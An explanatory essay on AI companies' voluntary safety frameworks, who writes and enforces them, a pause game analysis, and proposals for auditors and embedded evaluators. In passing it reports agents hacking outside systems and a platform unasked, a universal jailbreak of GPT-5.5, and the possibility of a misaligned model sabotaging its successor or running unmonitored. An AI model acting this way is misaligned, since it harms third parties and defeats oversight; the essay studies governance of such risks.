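# Who writes AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and who checks them

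## What safety frameworks are and who takes part in them

A safety framework is a published policy in which a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) explains how it will look for catastrophic risks in those models and what it will do if it finds one. The usual concerns are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and models that escape human control or take over AI research. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Under European and Californian rules, some developers are now expected to have one, and they have to obey the document they wrote.

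### From a test to a release decision

While a hypothetical model called Heron is still being trained, its developer's safety staff write threat models, which describe plausible ways a model could lead to mass harm. In one of them, someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of biology uses Heron to make a known pathogen.

The staff then run evaluations, which are tests of what Heron can do or tends to do. They might compare its answers to biology questions with those of experts, or run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others work without it. The tests have to draw out everything the model is capable of, because a version of Heron that refuses dangerous questions will score badly, and that score doesn't measure what a determined person could get from it after removing the refusals.

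Next, the staff compare the results with a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit research group METR, reprints the detailed wording. A model counts as High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat.

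If Heron crosses that line, the developer may still release it, but only with safeguards such as filters on biology questions, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and tighter security around the model weights (the files of numbers that a thief could use to run a private copy). The developer must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so there are two thresholds in sequence, one for ability and one for remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, calls this an "if-then" structure and says it lets developers avoid building expensive safeguards years too early or rushing to build them too late. At OpenAI's Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

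Finally, a committee inside the company reads the evidence, and executives decide whether to release Heron, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own employees, and another before it goes to the public. It names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company held back for more time.

Frameworks often rely on terms that require judgement, such as whether help is "meaningful" or whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave it room to adapt. Numerical thresholds are rarer. xAI had one that required its models to show a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, records that xAI replaced this threshold with a qualitative criterion in June 2026.

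In December 2025 METR compared the twelve frameworks that then existed and counted how many contained each of nine parts.

| Part of a framework | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out full capability | 7 |
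| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| A policy for updates | 12 |

METR counted a part as present however weak the commitment was, so the twelves in the table are less impressive than they look. It is easy to promise some safeguards, some accountability and some updating in general terms. Only seven developers committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. Without that, testing can underestimate what the model can do, and every later step relies on the result. Not all twelve documents resemble the one that governs Heron. Cohere's, for instance, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Six of the twelve developers have revised their texts since METR counted.

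### Frameworks, pledges, codes and laws

A developer can change its own framework alone. A joint commitment is a pledge that several developers sign, often alongside a government, and no signatory can amend it alone. The main one is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The pledge carries no penalty, and by December 2025 only twelve of the twenty had published. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

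A code of practice is closer to law. Public authorities organise the drafting, companies choose whether to sign, and an official body supervises those that do. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must keep a safety and security framework, define measurable tiers of risk in it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework since 1 January 2026.

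The European code and the Californian statute both leave developers to set their own thresholds, though. Signatories of the code define their own tiers, and a Californian developer describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds. Heron's developer would still choose the point at which help with biology becomes too much, but breaking its own rule could now get it into legal trouble.

### Where the idea came from

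METR introduced the idea in a primer in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The South Korean internet company Naver and the coding start-up Magic published theirs that summer, and the remaining seven companies all did so in February 2025. This is why the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled within the year.

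When Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks for a September 2026 study, there were still only twelve developers with one. Developers have moved from writing frameworks to revising them. Anthropic's policy, for example, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the latest in METR's *Published company policies*.

### Who does what

Safety frameworks involve six jobs: drafting the text, approving it, carrying it out, checking that it is followed, deciding whether to stop a release, and deciding what the public may read. A few people in one company can hold most of these jobs.

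A developer's own staff draft its safety framework, sometimes with comments from outside experts, and its leadership approves it. Companies name an officer or a committee to carry the framework out. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, an AGI Safety Council at Google and a set of executive officers at Microsoft. Anthropic's officer decided with the chief executive whether certain measures were sufficient, and shared plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members.

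Established risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 separate the managers who handle a risk from the body that oversees them. Ziosi and colleagues found only hints of this oversight function in the frameworks. OpenAI has one of the clearer versions, a Safety and Security Committee of board members. But in its November 2026 account, OpenAI wrote only that the company's determinations "may" go to the advisory group and the board committee, so it is unclear which decisions reach them. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, similarly complained in its scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that the newest frameworks from five developers sometimes lack clear decision authority.

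Checking is where outsiders come in, and three kinds of organisation turn up again and again.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI agents and reviews developers' risk assessments; Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its funding comes from foundation and individual donations, support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but they give it extensive free access to their models.

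The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit, established in 2023, that works on best practices, safety research and information sharing. The Forum's *Membership* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members fund it through fees and supply its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. China's self-described counterpart is a network of existing institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) judged in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the network did not appear set up to test models itself.

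Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to launch their own safety standards organisation, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

If Heron's developer lets METR run tasks on the model for two weeks, METR learns what Heron can do. This is a useful evaluation, but METR doesn't learn from it whether the developer's staff ran the tests they had promised, or whether an executive overruled the safety team.

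In an external review, the developer writes a report arguing that Heron is safe enough to release. An outsider reads it, preferably with the confidential parts left in, and judges in writing whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR published such reviews of two Anthropic risk documents in March and May 2026, one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and one on automated research. It also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment.

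An audit examines a company, using non-public information to verify whether its claims and practices meet a standard, which could be the company's own framework. For Heron, the auditor would read the records of the release decision, interview staff and review past incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions of the model and limited internal information about the system and the decisions around it. A more extensive audit takes months and adds interviews across several departments and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. At the top level, the auditor verifies continuously, with a full understanding of the company's systems and hardware, and looks for active deception.

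Even the lowest level requires some knowledge of the company's decisions, which someone who has only tested the model does not have. METR has been careful about calling its work auditing. An early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and METR added that it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought outside evaluators should have.

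### Who gains, who pays, who knows and who can refuse

An outsider who finds a problem with Heron may have no power to stop it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is a real example. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the model's safeguards in general, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, and the release went ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the company had no obligation to listen to the testers. The case shows that the release decision was OpenAI's, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

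A company can also control which parts of an outside review are published. In November 2026 METR reported on how fast AI development was moving inside Anthropic, after the company had shared scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which passages to remove before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may well be right, but outside readers can't judge that without the missing passages.

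Questions of this kind belong to political economy, the study of how rules and institutions divide money, power and information. In Heron's case, the developer and its customers gain from a release. The developer bears the cost of a delay, but if a release goes badly, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The developer's staff know the test results, while everyone else knows only what the company chose or had to share. A developer can turn an evaluator away, an evaluator can decline to endorse a conclusion, and a public authority can say no only where a law lets it.

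A company's protections are less effective if its rivals do not adopt comparable ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says the companies themselves acknowledge this coordination problem. If a competitor has already released a model that helps a would-be poisoner as much as Heron would without its filters, those filters protect fewer people and still cost the same.

The same pressure affects how companies draft thresholds. A developer can measure Heron against a fixed historical baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021, or it can measure marginal risk, the risk Heron adds to what other models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed baseline may handicap a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards, whereas a marginal one can let risk rise gradually because each release seems to add little to the last. The Forum, whose fee-paying members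 are the companies a fixed baseline would hold back, regards the question as open and suggests that more consistent practice across the industry may help to settle it.

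## The case for companies writing and policing their own frameworks

President Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which he called "morally binding", on internal and outside reviews. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. AP also reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stress each company's responsibility for its own products. Venture capitalists and AI founders in San Francisco were delighted with the White House approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*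 (2026).

The White House argues that rules would slow down a valuable industry and that existing law can deal with wrongdoing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told AP that the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Prosecutors also tend to act after someone has broken a law, by which time an engineered pathogen could already have caused harm. Supporters can answer that the accord allows for legislation later.

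Anthropic makes more detailed arguments for company-written frameworks, although it holds only part of this view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants outside evaluators and new laws.

### Knowing the systems and keeping up with them

Heron's staff know how they trained the model and what its filters miss. Much of this knowledge is about a company's daily operations, as Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. To stop people from getting weapons advice out of Claude, staff had to build classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers) into the live product and keep them cheap and fast. They also had to placate customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that other companies offering Claude ran the same filters. A legislator would struggle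 to specify all these tasks.

Insiders can still write poor rules. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights may have led it to neglect duller security work. Insiders also can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

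A harder problem for the argument from expertise is that the people who know about a danger may not be the people who decide what to do about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company had the relevant knowledge and its executives didn't act on it. Defenders of self-policing can reply that the accord provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. That is a reasonable remedy, but defenders who rely on it concede that management needs someone else to check it.

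Speed is another advantage. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, from a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, argues that technology moves faster than legislation and that new capabilities appear faster than agencies can issue rules. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His company has revised its own policy quickly. It published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and by 2 April it had clarified two passages that readers found unclear, met two of its safety goals, and replaced one of those goals with more detailed ones.

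Speed is also a risk, because a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, and points out that he started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. But his reply also weakens the case for speed. Small clarifications took weeks and the substantive change took a year, so the advantage over a legislature is smaller than it first looks on the questions that matter most.

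### Forcing work and setting an example

A published policy can make a company do safety work that it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function, and he thinks it works mainly through embarrassment, because colleagues resist anyone who endangers a goal that leadership has publicly declared. His best example is Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse, activated with other safeguards in May 2025. He believes the company would not have made them so robust without something like the policy. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards, staff who wanted to alter the filters often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

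The mechanism worked much less well for the next level of safeguards. Readers generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became more capable. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon. He concluded that a goal has to be both ambitious and achievable to motivate anyone.

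One objection is that a company writing its own framework can choose whatever is convenient, while the protection people need depends on how dangerous the model is. Karnofsky doesn't think voluntary policies can bring the risk down to a low level, but he values them for reducing it somewhat. The evidence for even that reduction comes from one company, Anthropic, and from people who worked on its policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without one.

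One company's policy might also improve practices at other companies. Anthropic credits its own with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. That is plausible, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence, since METR was also developing and pitching the idea in 2023, with Karnofsky's help.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks this "Race to the Top" works. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also admits that the strategy has a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

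Companies can follow a bad example too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. The policy partly addresses this with a new promise that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund want other companies to copy this promise. But the cost condition limits it considerably, because the safeguards that companies most need a push to adopt are likely to be expensive.

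### An honest plan or a promise nobody will keep

Many readers took Anthropic's old policy as a promise to stop developing a model if the company couldn't make it safe enough. The new policy replaces that promise with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that the company can miss without breaking a commitment.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors weren't adopting similar ones. That would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment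 the company won't follow.

Karnofsky also argues that a Risk Report should be easier to write honestly, because a frank conclusion no longer stops development automatically. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause if it found that a model had crossed the next threshold. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

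This removes one reason to play down a risk but leaves others, such as sales and investment. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund compare this to a student grading their own homework, and note that the policy requires external review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic responds that hardly any suitable reviewers exist yet. Karnofsky says many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

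They also take the loss of the old promise seriously. While it stood, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done considerable damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They don't expect the same alarm if Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk in a report and then justifies the release. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, but their view improved as they looked at the Risk Reports and the roadmap, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

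Some readers feel that Anthropic has changed its story. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay AI "if needed". The commenter found it odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals kept going. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Anyone who relied on the old promise now has a reason to trust the new ones less.

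The argument from honesty justifies replacing a promise the company wasn't going to keep, but it doesn't show that the company should be the only judge of what replaces it, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it does. He expects some regulators to conclude from the rewrite that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he agrees with that conclusion.

### Why a developer won't pause alone

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that it would be acting alone. According to the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if careful developers pause while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses Amanda Askell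 and colleagues' definition of such problems, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

A small game with invented numbers helps show what the argument depends on. Heron's developer and one rival each decide whether to pause, without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, they get 3 points each, because they gain time to make their models safer. If both continue, they get 1 each. If only one pauses, it gets 0, and the one that continues gets 2 in the first version of the game and 4 in the second.

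| Heron's developer | Its points if the rival pauses | Its points if the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Continues, first version | 2 | 1 |
| Continues, second version | 4 | 1 |

In the first version, if the chance that the rival pauses is *p*, Heron's developer can expect 3*p* points from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from continuing. Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than one half. At a 40% chance, pausing is worth 1.2 points and continuing is worth 1.4, while at 60% pausing is worth 1.8 and continuing is worth 1.6.

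The rival makes the same calculation. Both pause if they expect each other to pause, and neither would then gain by racing instead, but both race if they expect a race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

In the second version, continuing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than the 3*p* from pausing. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pause does better by continuing, 4 points to 3. So both continue and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to pause wouldn't help, because a promise can only change *p*, and *p* no longer affects which choice is better.

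In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional promise is a good one to make in the assurance game. If the rival makes it too, and each can see that the other has stopped, *p* rises above one half and neither wants to cheat, so verification only has to reassure them.

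In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer has a motive to fake its pause, so someone has to punish developers caught cheating. A penalty of more than 1 point for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 2 points.

If the game repeats, the rival's threat to start again could deter cheating. A player that cheats gains one point in the first round but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. This works only if the rival notices quickly and can still catch up. Anthropic doubts both, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

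The first version also supports an argument against Anthropic's rewrite. If Heron's developer could convince its rival that it would pause no matter what, the rival would pause too, because it would get 3 by pausing and only 2 by continuing. In the second version, the rival would continue and get 4, and the careful developer would get nothing. Dropping an unconditional promise therefore makes much more sense if the industry is in the prisoner's dilemma, or if there are many rivals. If there are five, each with an independent 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is only about 33%.

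Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits today's industry, because he believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. A company that prefers a race even to a joint pause has no reason to sign an agreement.

### Which game the developers are in

Executives' public statements are weak evidence of whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). But in both games a developer gains when its rival pauses, whatever it plans to do itself, so it has reason to speak well of pausing. Past failed appeals don't settle the matter either. Felstead recalls the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training and attracted tens of thousands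 of signatures. No lab paused, which is what would happen in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in an assurance game if each company thought its rivals would probably carry on.

It would help more to know how long a developer that paused would need to catch up, and how much investors would reward one that kept going. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each new capability can help to justify the price. This raises the payoff for continuing alone towards 4. A serious chance that the developer continuing alone would itself suffer from an accident would lower that payoff, and if it fell below 3, the game would be an assurance game again.

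Rivals' reactions when one company holds back a model over safety concerns would also be evidence. If they delay their own releases, that suggests an assurance game, and if they hurry, a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over such concerns the day before the White House accord, but one case can't show much, since companies time their releases for many reasons.

If the second game is the right one, companies need enforcement, and American competition law makes it risky for them to arrange it among themselves. Courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead applies this rule to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides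 for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but companies have little assurance that the others will pause. A formal agreement with notification, verification and consequences for cheating would work better, but those features would also help prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

A safety defence might not succeed, since the Supreme Court rejected one from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. Felstead argues that most of the legal problem would disappear if Congress required the pause.

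Williams and Freund conclude that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and limits on the pace of development.

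## The case for outside evaluators working by agreement with companies

A developer could still write its own safety framework without being the only judge of its compliance. METR, or another competent outsider, would have enough access to find out whether Heron's developer ran the promised tests and whether the filters work, and could then tell the public. The developer would agree to this by contract, so nobody would have to wait for legislation.

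Supporters of this arrangement disagree about whether a law should follow. The White House accord relies on voluntary review, while Amodei had called in June 2026 for binding regulation that goes beyond transparency.

### What an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is the most detailed version of the proposal. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It has more than forty contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would probably do some of the auditing.

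An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security. It would also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against the company's own policies, any applicable regulations and the industry's best practices, which are only as demanding as the industry is. Without this second task, Heron's developer could pass by writing a weak framework and following it.

The auditor would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do damage before anyone outside can use it, and a test of one component may reveal little about the organisation around it.

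*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Feasibility and recommended use, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
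| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough access to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose Heron's developer claims that it monitors every internal use of the model. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor and read the company's description of where it runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could also question the engineers who operate it and compare their answers with internal records. Ruling out the possibility that the company was hiding an unmonitored copy would require an AAL-4 audit, and even a very good audit today can't do that.

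The higher levels require access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff. Developers have reasons to keep much of this secret. One remedy is to show the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another is to have an AI system summarise material the auditors can't see. This second remedy looks less reliable after the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents hacked a platform for open-source AI in July 2026. The investigators had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

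An audit can also go out of date within days, since developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if an assumption failed. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the systems that change fastest.

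### Boilers, Enron and banks

Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. Some inspection systems also began without government involvement. When a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). The association became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect vehicles and medical devices.

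An association that insures a boiler loses money if its inspector misses a fault, whereas an AI evaluator who misses one mostly risks embarrassment. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes involving insurers, partly by having governments require the developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

Financial auditing is a less encouraging precedent. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie say it ignored signs of fraud. In response to this and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. The 2026 proposal, the main argument for private auditing, also relies on government oversight. It includes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government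 approval.

Anthropic prefers to compare outside evaluators to the examiners that regulators station permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison describes the daily work well, but unlike an evaluator with a contract, a bank examiner represents an authority that the bank can't send away.

### What the companies offered and what the evaluators wanted

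Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was alarmed that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The first step of his plan was for each developer to give a permanent team of outside evaluators employee-like access. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Anthropic would take this step whatever its rivals did.

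The later steps were common standards among developers in democracies and then coordination between governments. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standards to work better if embedded evaluators can verify them. In the assurance game, Heron's developer wants to pause if it is confident that its rival has paused too. An evaluator inside the rival could provide that confidence if the contract let the evaluator speak and the rival wasn't training a model somewhere the evaluator couldn't see.

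Sam Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* (2026). OpenAI's more detailed principles later that month were more cautious. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four subjects for review: the company's safety cases, its critical safeguards, its models' dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment. OpenAI and the evaluators would agree on the scope in advance, and access would be proportionate and subject to legal, security and intellectual-property limits.

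In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because OpenAI describes the access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee gets.

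The evaluators had meanwhile set out their own terms. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluation groups signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR followed with a proposal on 14 October.

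The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR, quoted in Mother Jones, says outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have an employee's access to the code and infrastructure, including the training code. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that access to a finished model isn't enough because a misaligned model could sabotage its successor inside the company months before release, and because much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether the monitors cover every use.

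The letter and METR's proposal both call for private conversations with staff. An engineer who thinks Heron's monitor is missing things may not say so with a manager in the room.

The companies' promises and the evaluators' demands look most alike on publication. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, Amodei wrote that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and that Anthropic couldn't black out a conclusion just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". The letter's signatories would allow only a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also want evaluators to be able to go straight to the company's board. Reuters reported that METR asked for timely publication and for openness about redactions and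 limits on access. But a training method can be both a trade secret and the reason a model is dangerous, and the companies and evaluators were soon arguing about who could withhold which information.

The letter is most useful on retaliation. Its signatories want protection from vindictive lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also rule out evaluators that a developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or whose pay depends on their findings. But the letter proposes protection from retaliation only for evaluators, not for employees who talk to them. That gap began to look serious in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers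 are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

### Why a developer would agree

The commercial argument is that a careful company wants proof that it is careful. Outside reviews could help Amodei's "race to the top" by making it easier for customers to compare companies.

Developers could have a reason to invite auditors even without a law. Suppose four developers have safety practices worth 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. Customers can't tell them apart, so they assume that each is worth the average, 5. The developers at 8 and 6 invite auditors to show that they are better than that. Customers can now work out that the remaining two average 3, which gives the developer at 4 a reason to invite an auditor too. Only the developer at 2 still refuses, and customers can guess that its practices are the weakest. Economists call this process unravelling.

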